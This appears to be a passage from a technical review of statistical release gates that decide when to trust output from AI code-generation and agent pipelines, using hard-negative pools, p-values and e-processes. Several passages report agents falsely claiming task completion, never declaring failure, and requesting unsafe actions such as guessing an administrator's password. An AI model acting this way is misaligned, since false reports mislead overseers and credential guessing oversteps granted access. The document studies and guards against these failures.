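
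Instructions made a large difference to how often the models left the code alone, which the table gives as a share of each model's runs. In the last two rows, the code contained a faulty fix by a weaker model on 150 tasks, so leaving it alone was wrong.

| State of the code | Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already fixed | Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Already fixed | Edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
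| Already fixed | Reproduce the bug first | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Already fixed | Reproduce it, then fix or abstain | 80.5% | 88.5% |
| Faulty fix | Bug report only | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Faulty fix | Reproduce it, then fix or abstain | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Explicit permission to abstain raised abstention on both kinds of code. With either instruction, both models abstained at least as often when a repair was needed as when it was not. This comparison is rough because the two groups contain different bugs, and those with a faulty fix may be harder. The explicit permission seems to have made the agents more reluctant to act without making them better at telling finished work from unfinished work. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its correct abstentions only from 61.5% to 65.8%.

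The failure could lie in noticing the problem or in acting on it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, separated the two with ImpasseBench. They introduced twelve kinds of fault into 102 solvable repair tasks, including read-only files, missing packages and connections that recover after a retry. For each lasting fault, they defined in advance which observations would be enough to establish it. They then ran eight models for up to 80 steps per run.

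When only outside help could remove the fault, the agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, on average within eight steps. They still made 39 more tool calls on average, and used up the whole budget in 34.0% of runs. Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs, such as guessing an administrator's password, came after the agents had enough evidence. The agents could already end a run by reporting that they had not verified their work. When the researchers added a tool for passing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that exhausted the budget fell to 6.7%.

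Using the tool led to failure in ten runs, where the agent reported a temporary fault that another retry would have cleared. Some models rarely used the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in only 20% of the runs that needed it. In a separate test with this model, Chen and colleagues added reminders when evidence of a fault had accumulated, and removed the fault whenever the agent asked for help. The reminders raised the share of successful repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%. These tasks were infeasible only while the fault lasted, so an operator who keeps them in a calibration set needs to record the state of the environment along with the label.

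### Screening before generation

A pipeline can catch some infeasible tasks before it generates anything. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) describe one that does this in *CURA*, a paper mainly about alarms for runs in progress. Before any planning, a model inspects files, windows and web pages and decides whether the task is possible. They tested the pipeline on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. The model rejected 20 of the 27 tasks that the benchmark's designers had marked as infeasible, and none of the other 334.

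The agent claimed to have completed all seven of the infeasible tasks that got past the screen. If a completion claim counts as a release, the screen alone left a false-release probability of 7/27, or 26%, though with so few tasks the true figure could be from about 11% to 46%. There were no false refusals among the 334 feasible tasks, so the false-refusal rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence.

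After the screen, the agent's own reports gave little protection. The pipeline failed on 71 tasks, and the agent claimed completion on 64 of them. It had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. Of its 331 completion claims, 19% were false. A weaker agent declared failure 142 times on the same tasks, so willingness to admit failure does not always increase with ability.

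A screen can save money and prevent damage by refusing a task before execution, which a later gate cannot do. A correct refusal cost $0.007 on average, compared with $0.369 for an infeasible task that got through, and it came before the executor had changed any files. The screen could operate the desktop, though, and in one run it left a temporary file behind. On 14 tasks it used up its 20 turns without reaching a verdict and passed the task as feasible. A release gate's default is safer because it abstains when time runs out.

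The screen checks for signs that a task is impossible for anyone, so it catches few tasks that are merely too hard for the pipeline. Only seven of the 71 failures came from tasks that the designers had marked infeasible. A gate after generation has to handle the other 64, because the evidence about them appears only after the pipeline has attempted the task.

When an operator uses both a screen and a gate, the false-release probability is the share of infeasible tasks that pass the screen multiplied by the gate's release rate on those tasks. If the screen lets through 26% and the gate releases on 10% of those, the false-release probability is 2.6%. This holds only if the operator measured the 10% on infeasible tasks that had passed the screen. If the gate was calibrated on all infeasible tasks, all its false releases might be on the deceptive tasks that the screen misses, and the combined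 rate could still be 10%. The screen may also change the trajectories. In the pipeline that Kumar and colleagues tested, the planner receives the screen's findings, so anyone who adds such a screen to an existing pipeline needs to recalibrate the gate.

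## Turning evaluator scores into a release rule

An evaluator score is hard to interpret on its own. Passing 29 of 30 visible tests is strong evidence that a program is correct only if wrong programs rarely pass that many. Cho and Sun therefore rank each new score among earlier scores of wrong candidates. They convert the rank into a p-value and combine the p-values from successive rounds. The gate releases the current candidate once the combined evidence reaches a threshold that depends on α.

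### The hard-negative pool

In machine learning, a hard negative is a wrong case that looks right. To collect hard negatives, the operator runs the pipeline on calibration tasks similar to those expected in deployment and records the evaluator score of every candidate. The generator and evaluator must be the same ones used in deployment, because a different model would make different mistakes. The adjudicator then checks each candidate, and the operator discards the correct ones and keeps the top share of the remaining scores. These scores form the hard-negative pool, which the gate uses unchanged for every later task.

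In the MBPP+ experiment, the calibration tasks yielded 309 wrong but executable programs. Cho and Sun kept the top 55% of these programs' scores, including ties at the cutoff, which left a pool of 170 scores, 24 of them perfect. With ten programs per task, those 24 could come from as few as three tasks, so the pool may hold less information than 170 independent scores would.

The low scores have to be removed because obvious failures make ordinary scores look exceptional. Suppose a pool contains 100 wrong candidates, 10 of which score 0.9 or more. A new score of 0.9 is then in the top 10%. If the operator adds 900 candidates that fail almost every test, the same score moves into the top 1%, although the number of convincing failures hasn't changed. An infeasible task may produce mostly convincing failures, and comparing them with obvious ones would then overstate the evidence.

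Building the pool requires a verdict on each candidate but no feasibility label, so the pool can include wrong programs from tasks that the pipeline later solved. Grading errors distort the pool much as they distort feasibility labels. The gate becomes stricter when the adjudicator wrongly rejects high-scoring programs and laxer when it wrongly accepts them.

### From score to p-value

Let n be the number of scores in the pool. After round t, the gate computes

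p_t = (1 + number of pool scores at least as high as S_t) / (n + 1).

A small p_t means few convincing failures have scored this well. The 1 in the numerator keeps the value above zero even when a new score is higher than every score in the pool.

The table applies the formula to three scores from the experiment, first with the chosen pool and then with a pool of all 309 failures. Cho and Sun report the count of 24, and the other two counts follow from the p-values they report.

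| Visible tests passed | Pool scores at least as high | p with the top 55% (170 scores) | p with all failures (309 scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 24 | 25/171 = 0.146 | 25/310 = 0.081 |
| 29 of 30 | 36 | 37/171 = 0.216 | 37/310 = 0.119 |
| 26 of 30 | 50 | 51/171 = 0.298 | 51/310 = 0.165 |

The 139 extra scores in the larger pool are all low, so they don't change the counts in the second column. They only increase the denominator, which lowers every p-value in the last column.

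To decide what share of the top-scoring failures to keep in the pool, Cho and Sun computed p-values for 88 wrong programs from ten infeasible tasks in a separate set. If the p-values are valid, at most 20% of them should be 0.20 or lower, and the same should hold at every other level. With all failures in the pool, 37 of the 88 programs (42%) had a p-value of 0.20 or lower, so that pool gave wrong programs low p-values far too often. With only the top 55% of failures in the pool, 10 programs (11%) had a p-value that low.

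This check takes all the programs together, whereas the guarantee depends on what happens within each run. The operator also needs a third set of tasks for the final test, because the second set has already influenced the choice of pool.

### The dominance assumption

The p-values are valid if infeasible tasks produce high scores no more often than the pool does. Cho and Sun's assumption is that, for every round t and every score s,

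P(S_t ≥ s | history up to round t − 1, pool, F = 0) ≤ (number of pool scores at least s) / n.

The history consists of the task and all earlier candidates and scores. For the MBPP+ pool, the assumption means that, whatever the history, the next program on an infeasible task has at most a 24/170 (14.1%) chance of a perfect visible score and at most a 36/170 (21.2%) chance of passing at least 29 tests.

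The assumption also implies that an infeasible task can never score above the highest score in the pool, because the limit is zero for scores above that point. For example, if the pool has no perfect scores but an infeasible task could receive one, the assumption is violated.

The condition has to hold given the history because an average over tasks can hide repeated perfect scores on the same task. Suppose one infeasible task in eight earned a perfect score in every round and the others never did. Perfect scores would make up 12.5% of the total, which is within the 14.1% limit, but the gate would receive only perfect scores for those tasks.

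The assumption leads to a valid p-value in a few steps. Take the level 0.15 and the pool of 170 scores.

1. For p_t to be at most 0.15, the numerator can be at most 0.15 × 171 = 25.65. At most 24 pool scores can therefore be as high as S_t.
2. This means that S_t is higher than the 25th-highest score in the pool.
3. At most 24 of the 170 pool scores are higher than the 25th-highest. By the dominance assumption, the probability that S_t is higher is at most 24/170, or 14.1%.
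4. The probability that p_t is at most 0.15 is therefore below 15%, as a valid p-value requires.

For a general level u, 24 becomes k, the largest whole number no greater than (n + 1)u − 1. The probability is then at most k/n, which never exceeds u.

### Why exchangeability is unavailable

The formula for p_t comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank a new case among calibration cases. These methods usually assume that the new score and the calibration scores are exchangeable. With 170 calibration scores, each of the 171 scores is then equally likely to be the highest, so the new one is highest with probability 1/171 (ignoring ties). This holds for any distribution of scores and doesn't require assuming that the pool is harder than the new case.

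A loop that revises its own work does not have this symmetry. The model writes its fifth program after seeing how the first four performed, so the fifth score depends on the earlier ones. Swapping the fifth score with one from the pool would change the joint distribution.

Even with exchangeable data, combining the rounds would require care. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) explains that p-values computed from the same calibration set depend on one another, and each is valid only on average over possible calibration sets. A user with an unlucky set can therefore get misleading results repeatedly. The paper offers adjusted p-values that are valid, with high probability, for the particular calibration set in use. Cho and Sun get the same protection by assuming that their particular pool dominates, which leaves the operator responsible for ensuring this.

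Another standard approach, the likelihood ratio, would multiply the evidence in each round by how many times more probable the new score is on a feasible task than on an infeasible one. The operator would need both probabilities given the full history, and nobody has them for a language model that revises code. The dominance assumption requires less, since it only limits how often high scores occur on infeasible tasks.

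### Why the first small p-value is not enough

A valid p-value controls the error at a single look. The simplest release rule would release output at the first round in which p_t ≤ α, so its error can grow with each additional look. Suppose that each look at an infeasible task has a 5% chance of producing p_t ≤ 0.05, independently of the others. With ten looks, the rule would release output on 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of infeasible tasks. With 20 looks, it would release output on about 64%.

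Cho and Sun prove a version that does not require independence. The result assumes that each round on an infeasible task has some minimum chance of producing a small p-value, whatever happened in earlier rounds. If these minimum chances add up to m, the probability of release is at least 1 − exp(−m). For ten rounds at 5%, m is 0.5, so the probability is at least 39%. If the loop could run forever and the minimum chance stayed the same, a false release would eventually be certain. The risk is smaller when the loop repeats itself. If all ten rounds always gave the same p-value, the probability of a false release would be no higher than with one round.

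Scientists face the same problem when they check their results repeatedly and stop as soon as a p-value is small enough. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) links the recent reproducibility crisis in science largely to the misuse of p-values in such situations.

The traditional remedy is to divide α by the number of rounds. With α = 0.10 and ten rounds, the gate would release output only if a round's p-value were 0.01 or lower. This correction is valid however the rounds depend on one another. With the MBPP+ pool, however, the gate would never release anything, because even a perfect score has a p-value of 0.146. A larger pool would not help if one in seven of its scores were still perfect. Since no single round can provide enough evidence, the gate has to combine evidence from several.

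### Evidence as a bet

Ramdas and Wang define an e-value as a nonnegative test statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, interpret it as the result of a bet against the null hypothesis. In the release problem, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the task is feasible. The bet is set up so that, if the task is infeasible, the gambler does not gain money on average. If the gambler's money multiplies many times, either the gambler was very lucky or the task is feasible.

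An e-process extends the bet over many rounds. Cho and Sun define it as a sequence of values E_0, E_1, E_2, ... that starts at 1 and never goes negative. If the task is infeasible, the expected value after the next round, given everything so far, is no higher than the current value. Statisticians call such a sequence a test supermartingale. *Betting on Bets* (2026) uses a broader definition, which requires only that the expected value be at most 1 whenever one decides to stop. Every test supermartingale meets that condition.

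The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. For any e-process, if the null hypothesis is true,

P(E_t ≥ 1/α in any round t) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. The expected final amount is still at most 1. If the gambler reaches 1/α with probability v, those cases contribute at least v/α to this expectation, and the other cases contribute at least zero. So v/α is at most 1, and v is at most α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example that the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is at most one half.

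A gate that releases output when E_t reaches 1/α therefore keeps the false-release probability at or below α, if E_t is an e-process on infeasible tasks. For α = 0.10, the evidence E_t must reach 10. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026), which uses e-processes to decide when a model can stop reasoning, notes that the limit holds no matter how often one checks the evidence. An ordinary p-value needs a sample size fixed in advance.

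### The betting function

A betting function f converts each p-value into a factor that multiplies the evidence. Cho and Sun use

f(p) = c · min(p^−η, M).

The exponent η lies between 0 and 1. A higher η gives more weight to small p-values and imposes a larger penalty for big ones. M caps the reward for very small p-values. The constant c scales the function so that the area under it between p = 0 and p = 1 is exactly 1. Working out the area gives

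c = (1 − η) / (1 − η · M^(−(1 − η)/η)).

Vovk and Wang prove that a decreasing function f turns every valid p-value into an e-value if and only if the area under f between 0 and 1 is at most 1. If p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of f(p) equals this area. Any other valid p-value is no more likely to be small, and f(p) is larger when p is smaller, so its average f(p) can't exceed the area.

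Cho and Sun set η = 0.7 in their main experiment. The other two values, M = 10 and c ≈ 0.406, are inferred from their published results. With M = 10, the formula gives c ≈ 0.406, and the resulting function reproduces the evidence values in their examples. In their supplement, where evidence is measured on a logarithmic scale relative to a run in which every p-value is 1, release after ten rounds requires 11.32. This amount should equal ln 10 − 10 ln c, which also gives c ≈ 0.406.

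With these settings, the evidence grows when p is below 0.276 and shrinks when p is above 0.276. A perfect score multiplies the evidence by 1.559, and a score of 29 out of 30 multiplies it by 1.185. A program that scores no higher than anything in the pool has p = 1, which multiplies the evidence by 0.406. Recovering from that loss takes about two rounds with perfect scores.

The function needs a cap because no p-value from this pool can be below 0.146, so any reward reserved for smaller values is wasted. Without a cap, c would fall to 0.3 and a perfect score would multiply the evidence by only 1.15. Ten perfect rounds would then bring the evidence to about 4.1, and the gate could never release output at α = 0.10. A cap of 3.84 would raise the factor for a perfect score to 1.90, so four perfect rounds would be enough for release.

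The operator has to choose η and M in advance. The betting function may change between rounds, but only in response to earlier rounds. Vovk and Wang point out that choosing the most favourable exponent after seeing the p-value does not produce a valid e-value. They also show that no valid function can give a factor above 1/p. With this pool, that limit is 6.84 for a perfect score, so any valid function needs at least two rounds to reach 10.

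Multiplying the factors is like betting everything won so far on the next round. The product is valid here because the dominance assumption holds given the history, so the expected factor on an infeasible task is at most 1 in each round, whatever happened before. Vovk and Wang show that averaging e-values is valid under any dependence, but an average cannot exceed its largest member, so ten perfect scores would average 1.559, far below the threshold.

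Once the operator has chosen the pool, α, η, M and T_max, the gate works as follows:

1. Set E = 1 before the first round.
2. After each round, compute p from the candidate's score and the pool.
3. Multiply E by f(p).
4. If E is at least 1/α, release the current candidate and stop.
5. Otherwise, continue to the next round, or abstain if T_max rounds have passed.

### Task 598 round by round

The table shows how the evidence grew on task 598, the Armstrong number problem, with α = 0.10. The values for rounds 4 to 6 come from multiplying by the factor for a perfect score.

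| Round | Visible tests passed | Correct | p | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 of 30 | No | 0.298 | 0.947 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 30 of 30 | Yes | 0.146 | 1.559 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 30 of 30 | Yes | 0.146 | 1.559 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 30 of 30 | Yes | 0.146 | 1.559 | 3.59 |
| 5 | 30 of 30 | Yes | 0.146 | 1.559 | 5.60 |
| 6 | 30 of 30 | Yes | 0.146 | 1.559 | 8.73 |
| 7 | 30 of 30 | Yes | 0.146 | 1.559 | 13.62 |

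The weak first score reduced the evidence slightly, to 0.947. Each perfect score then raised it by 56%, and it passed 10 in round 7, where the gate released a correct program. A rule requiring a single p-value of 0.10 or lower would never have released anything on this task. Accumulating evidence delayed the release, since the pipeline had a correct program in round 2 and generated five more before the release. The threshold would have been 5 with α = 0.20, leading to a release in round 5, and 20 with α = 0.05, leading to a release in round 8.

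On task 74, every program passed 29 visible tests but was wrong. The evidence grew by 18.5% per round and reached 5.47 after ten rounds, below the release threshold of 10, so the gate abstained. Had the loop continued with the same score, the evidence would have exceeded the threshold in round 14 and the gate would have released a wrong program.

The result depended on the choice of pool. With all 309 failures in the pool and the same betting function, each score of 29 out of 30 would have multiplied the evidence by 1.80, and the gate would have released a wrong program in round 4. A very strict pool makes release too difficult. With only the top 35% of failures, or 127 scores, a perfect score would multiply the evidence by 1.27, and a task would need perfect scores in all ten rounds to be released.

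The gate can release a faulty candidate because the accumulated evidence is about the task, not the particular candidate being released. If the seventh program on task 598 had failed one visible test, the evidence would still have risen from 8.73 to 10.35, and the gate would have released the program even though the evaluator had just shown it to be faulty. An operator can prevent this by also requiring the released candidate to pass every visible test. If the evidence reaches the threshold on a candidate that fails a test, the gate then waits for the next one that passes them all. The false-release bound still holds because the extra condition can only prevent or delay releases.

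### How strict the threshold is

Ville's inequality gives an upper limit on the false-release probability, which may actually be much lower. Evidence often overshoots the threshold, as on task 598, where it jumped from 8.73 to 13.62. Other runs end with evidence that never reached the threshold, as on task 74. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes the inequality as "quite tight" in practice, but ten rounds with coarse scores make the bound looser than a long sequence of small bets would.

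The operator can estimate that slack from the pool. If the dominance assumption holds, the worst case is an infeasible task whose scores behave like independent draws from the pool. Applying Ville's inequality to the rescaled fourth power of the evidence, using the counts in the first table, shows that the evidence for such a task has at most about a 1.6% chance of reaching 10 within ten rounds, compared with the 10% the operator allowed.

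An operator could use some of this slack to release output sooner. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a test with a fixed maximum number of steps can use a threshold below 1/α if the necessary quantities can be computed under the null hypothesis. The guarantee then doesn't cover any monitoring beyond that maximum. For the release gate, the operator could simulate many ten-round runs of random draws from the pool and choose the lowest threshold that at most 10% of the runs reach.

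However, the simulation would be only as reliable as the dominance assumption, which can fail when a pipeline keeps repeating a convincing mistake. On task 74, any threshold of 5.46 or lower would have released a wrong program within the ten rounds.

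## What the code-generation experiment shows

For the MBPP+ experiment, Cho and Sun kept only problems with at least 100 usable tests (tests that the benchmark's own solution passes), so that each could have 30 visible and 70 hidden tests. The generator, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, dates from 2024 and has seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It wrote ten programs per task, each at most 240 tokens (word fragments) long. This limit is part of the pipeline, so a task that needs a longer program would count as infeasible even if the model could write one without the limit.

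The final results come from 178 tasks that were not used to build or choose the hard-negative pool. The pipeline wrote at least one correct program for 148 of them, so those counted as feasible. It wrote none for the other 30.

### Results on the held-out tasks

Cho and Sun compared the gate with three simpler rules. The single-step rule releases a program as soon as its own p-value is at most α. The entropy rule releases a program if the model's average uncertainty while writing it was no higher than the average for correct programs on the tasks that supplied the pool. The stability rule releases a program once two successive scores differ by at most one visible test and the current program passes at least 24 of the 30.

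The counts in the table follow from the published rates.

| Rule | α | Releases on 30 infeasible tasks | Releases on 148 feasible tasks | Wrong releases on feasible tasks | Average release round, feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated evidence | 0.20 | 1 (3.3%) | 119 (80.4%) | 0 | 4.3 |
| Accumulated evidence | 0.10 | 0 | 114 (77.0%) | 0 | 6.3 |
| Accumulated evidence | 0.05 | 0 | 110 (74.3%) | 1 (0.9%) | 7.2 |
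| Single step | 0.20 | 2 (6.7%) | 147 (99.3%) | 4 (2.7%) | 1.4 |
| Single step | 0.10 or 0.05 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Entropy | – | 23 (76.7%) | 116 (78.4%) | 14 (12.1%) | 2.0 |
| Stability | – | 7 (23.3%) | 138 (93.2%) | 4 (2.9%) | 2.5 |

At α = 0.10, the gate released nothing on the infeasible tasks and released a correct program on 77% of the feasible ones. The single-step rule released nothing on either kind of task at this level, because even a perfect score has a p-value of 0.146.

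The entropy rule released output on almost the same share of infeasible tasks as feasible ones, so it was hardly better than random release at telling them apart. The stability rule did distinguish between them, but still released output on almost a quarter of the infeasible tasks. Neither rule has a setting for α, and Cho and Sun did not tune either rule's threshold to a target false-release rate. A stability rule that required more than 24 passed tests might have done much better, so the comparison is evidence only against the settings they tested.

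The single-step rule at α = 0.20 is a more demanding comparison. A score of 29 out of 30 has a p-value of 0.216, which is above 0.20, so the rule releases the first program that passes every visible test. An operator could apply it without a pool or an e-process. Over all 178 tasks, it released 143 correct programs and six wrong ones. The gate at α = 0.10 released 114 correct programs and no wrong ones, so it gave up 29 correct outputs to avoid six wrong ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile if a wrong output does more than about five times as much harm as a correct one does good. The gate also needed more computing. It generated about 7.6 programs per task, counting the ten generated for each abstention, compared with 2.8 for the simpler rule.

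But the simpler rule has no useful guarantee. The gate's dominance assumption allows an infeasible task up to a 14.1% chance of a perfect score in each round. If the rounds were independent and every chance were that high, a rule that releases the first perfect score would release output on 78% of infeasible tasks within ten rounds. The rule did far better in this experiment because few infeasible tasks produced a perfect score.

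### What 30 infeasible tasks can establish

The gate made no false releases in 30 infeasible tasks, but its false-release probability could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. If the true probability is a, the gate releases nothing on m infeasible tasks with probability (1 − a)^m. Setting this equal to δ, the accepted chance of being wrong, and solving for a gives an upper limit of 1 − δ^(1/m), which is 9.5% for m = 30 and δ = 0.05. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) uses the same formula to certify programs that check written-out reasoning.

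The experiment barely supports α = 0.10. At 95% confidence, that target requires at least 29 infeasible tasks without a false release, and the experiment had 30. A target of 0.05 requires 59, so observing no false releases at α = 0.05 is compatible with a true rate almost twice the target. That result also adds no independent support, because it comes from the same 30 trajectories. At α = 0.20, one false release in 30 gives an upper limit of 14.9%, well below the target.

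Even the 9.5% limit assumes that the results did not influence the design. Cho and Sun compared four values of the betting exponent η on these same tasks and described their main setting, 0.7, as the most stable compromise. An operator who chose the exponent from that comparison would have to correct for having tried four values. The standard correction, dividing δ by four, raises the upper limit to 13.6%, too high to support α = 0.10. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), which tests a different release system, avoids this problem by fixing its decision rule before observing the outcome and applying it once to tasks the designers had not seen.

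The data show that the gate makes fewer false releases than the stability rule. The two disagreed on seven infeasible tasks, and each time it was the stability rule that released output. If both were equally prone to false releases, all seven disagreements would go against the stability rule with probability 1 in 128. The single-step rule at α = 0.20 differed from the gate at α = 0.10 on only two infeasible tasks, which would happen by chance one time in four. The experiment therefore cannot show that accumulating evidence made false releases rarer than waiting for a perfect score did.

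Most of the infeasible tasks were easy for the gate to reject. The single-step rule released output on only two of the 30, so no more than two ever produced a perfect visible score. At α = 0.10, the gate releases output only if the evidence reaches 10, which takes at least three perfect scores. Without any, the evidence cannot rise above 5.47 in ten rounds, so the gate could not have released anything on the other 28 tasks. An operator whose infeasible tasks produce perfect scores more often can therefore expect a less favourable result. The one false release at α = 0.20 was on task 74, in the last round.

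The mix of tasks was also favourable, since only 17% were infeasible. None of the 114 releases at α = 0.10 was wrong, so the selective risk on this mix is below 2.6% at 95% confidence. If 90% of tasks were infeasible and the true false-release probability were 9.5%, about 53% of released outputs would be wrong, even if every release on a feasible task were correct.

### What limits useful release

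At α = 0.10, the gate abstained on 34 tasks that the pipeline had solved at least once, possibly because their trajectories looked too much like those of infeasible tasks. As the first section explained, the feasible release rate can exceed the false-release probability by at most the total variation distance between the two kinds of trajectory. With α = 0.05, releasing output on 80% of feasible tasks is therefore possible only if that distance is at least 0.75.

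The results give an estimate of this distance, which must be at least as large as the difference between any rule's two release rates. The single-step rule at α = 0.20 released output on 99.3% of feasible tasks and 6.7% of infeasible ones, a difference of 0.93. With pessimistic rates of 97% and 20%, which allow for the small samples, the difference is still 0.77. At α = 0.05, a distance of 0.77 would allow a feasible release rate of up to 82%, compared with the 74% that the gate achieved. The similarity of the trajectories therefore probably did not limit the gate's feasible release rate.

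A better explanation is that bad early rounds keep the evidence low. If the first two programs don't outscore anything in the pool and the other eight have perfect scores, the evidence reaches only about 5.8. The gate then abstains at α = 0.10, even though the pipeline may have written eight correct programs.

Cho and Sun also prove a power theorem, which gives a minimum probability of release on feasible tasks. It measures the gain in each round on a logarithmic scale, relative to the worst possible p-value of 1:

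Z_t = ln f(p_t) − ln f(1).

Here f is the betting function, and the gain is zero if p_t = 1. The evidence after T rounds is the product of the factors f(p_t), so it reaches 1/α if the gains add up to at least

A = ln(1/α) − T · ln f(1).

With α = 0.10, ten rounds and f(1) = 0.406, the required gain A is 11.32.

The theorem assumes that correct programs on feasible tasks supply enough gain. More precisely, before each round one takes the expected gain from a correct program given the history so far, counting a wrong program as zero. The sum of these expectations over T rounds must be at least B, however the trajectory develops. If B is greater than A, then

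P(release by round T | F = 1) ≥ 1 − exp(−2(B − A)² / (T · Z_max²)),

where Z_max is the largest gain that the pool's size and the betting function allow in one round. The proof shows that the total gain rarely falls far below its expected value.

In the main setting, the theorem gives no guarantee. Between 81% and 86% of feasible tasks had a correct program in each round, and a correct program brought an average gain of 1.34. Over ten rounds, the average gain from correct programs was 11.23, just short of the 11.32 required. B must hold for every possible history, so it would be lower than this average.

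The gate still released output on 77% of feasible tasks because the gains were unevenly distributed. On at least half of the 114 tasks where it released output, all ten programs were correct and passed every visible test. Each of these tasks had a total gain of 13.46, well above the requirement. On the 34 tasks where the gate abstained, the gain from correct programs alone never met the requirement.

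The theorem's guarantee is weak even for a flawless pipeline. If every program on every feasible task were correct and had a perfect score, the gate would always release output in round 6. But with B = 13.46 and Z_max = 2.30, the formula guarantees a release probability of only 16%. The theorem is more useful for showing that it would help to generate correct programs more often or to use an evaluator that better separates them from convincing failures.

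### Fewer tests and different bets

Cho and Sun repeated the experiment with 10 and 20 visible tests, and with betting exponents from 0.3 to 0.9. The table gives their results at α = 0.10. The last column, calculated from the betting function, gives the evidence a task would have if all ten programs had perfect scores. Release requires evidence of at least 10.

| Visible tests | η | Releases on infeasible tasks | Releases on feasible tasks | Wrong releases on feasible tasks | Average release round, feasible tasks | Evidence after ten perfect scores |
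|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0% | 0% | – | – | about 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0% | 65% | 1% | 9.0 | about 14.5 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 0% | 77% | 0% | 6.3 | 85 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | – | – | 9.2 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0% | 68% | 1% | 8.0 | 24 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 3% | 82% | 2% | 4.4 | 500 |

With fewer visible tests, more wrong programs pass all of them, so a perfect score is weaker evidence. Judging from the rounds in which releases occurred, the p-value of a perfect score rises to about 0.19 with 20 tests and 0.22 with ten. A task with ten tests cannot reach the threshold in ten rounds, however well its programs score. A task with 20 tests can be released at α = 0.10 but not at α = 0.05, which requires evidence of 20.

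Cho and Sun conclude that using fewer tests mainly reduces useful releases and weakens protection against false ones only slightly, but the evidence is thin. At α = 0.20, the false-release rate rose from 3% with 30 tests to 9% with 10, a difference of only about two tasks. The 9% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 30, so the set of infeasible tasks must have differed slightly when the pipeline ran with 10 tests.

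Raising η makes each perfect score count for more. At η = 0.3, ten perfect scores leave the evidence just short of 10, so the gate never releases anything. At η = 0.9, the gate releases output in round 4 on a task with perfect scores from the start, but high scores on wrong programs also count for more. The only false release at this setting was again on task 74, this time in round 9. One false release in 30 tasks is still within the 10% limit, and the theoretical bound is the same for every η if the dominance assumption holds. The choice of η therefore affects how much of the permitted error the gate uses.

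### A correct release with help from wrong programs

Task 643 is to write a function that checks whether a word contains the letter z between its first and last letters. The pipeline alternated between correct and wrong programs, and the wrong ones always passed 29 of the 30 visible tests.

| Round | Visible tests passed | Correct | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Yes | 1.56 |
| 2 | 29 | No | 1.85 |
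| 3 | 29 | No | 2.19 |
| 4 | 29 | No | 2.60 |
| 5 | 30 | Yes | 4.05 |
| 6 | 29 | No | 4.80 |
| 7 | 30 | Yes | 7.48 |
| 8 | 29 | No | 8.87 |
| 9 | 30 | Yes | 13.83 |
| 10 | 30 | Yes | 21.57 |

At α = 0.10, the gate released the correct program in round 9. At α = 0.12, the threshold would have been 8.33, and the gate would have released the wrong program in round 8, as it would have for any α between about 0.113 and 0.133. At all three levels that Cho and Sun report (0.05, 0.10 and 0.20), the gate happens to select a correct program on this task.

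The evidence is about the task, not the individual program, so high scores from wrong programs also count. The five wrong programs in the first nine rounds together multiplied the evidence by 2.3. Without them, the four correct programs would have brought it to only 5.9, and the gate would not have released anything in round 9.

Because the task is feasible, a wrong release in round 8 would have counted towards q, the error rate among releases on feasible tasks, and not as a false release. Requiring the released program to pass every visible test, as suggested in the previous section, would have delayed the release at α = 0.12 until round 9, when the program was correct.

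At α = 0.10, the gate released output on 114 tasks. On 109 of them, the gain from correct programs was enough by itself to reach the threshold. On the other five, including task 643, the gate reached the threshold only with additional gain from wrong programs. All five of those releases were correct, but five is too few to give much assurance about other tasks of the same kind.

### Whether the results carry over

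No other team appears to have published a replication of the MBPP+ experiment. Related studies test different rules. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning*, for example, used a four-billion-parameter model to write plans and a separate acceptance layer to control which were released. The model marked invented plans as ready on nearly all the unanswerable tasks that reached it, and the acceptance layer rejected all of those plans. This result supports separating generation from release, but the study doesn't test a hard-negative pool or accumulated evidence.

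A later study, *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026), used newer models to answer questions about financial reports. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and GPT-6 Luna scored them. The study did not rerun the MBPP+ gate, but it tested rules that release an answer after three or five high scores in a row. When a high score meant at least 0.90 or 0.95, between 5.7% and 8.2% of the released answers were wrong, above the study's 5% limit.

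The newer pipeline also benefited much more from extra rounds, with its share of correct answers rising from 54% in the first round to 89% in the tenth. On the feasible MBPP+ tasks, the small coding model's share of correct programs fell from 85% in the first round to 81% in the tenth, so its extra rounds mainly provided more evidence. A pipeline that improves over successive rounds may start with several low scores, which the gate would penalise even if the final answer were correct.

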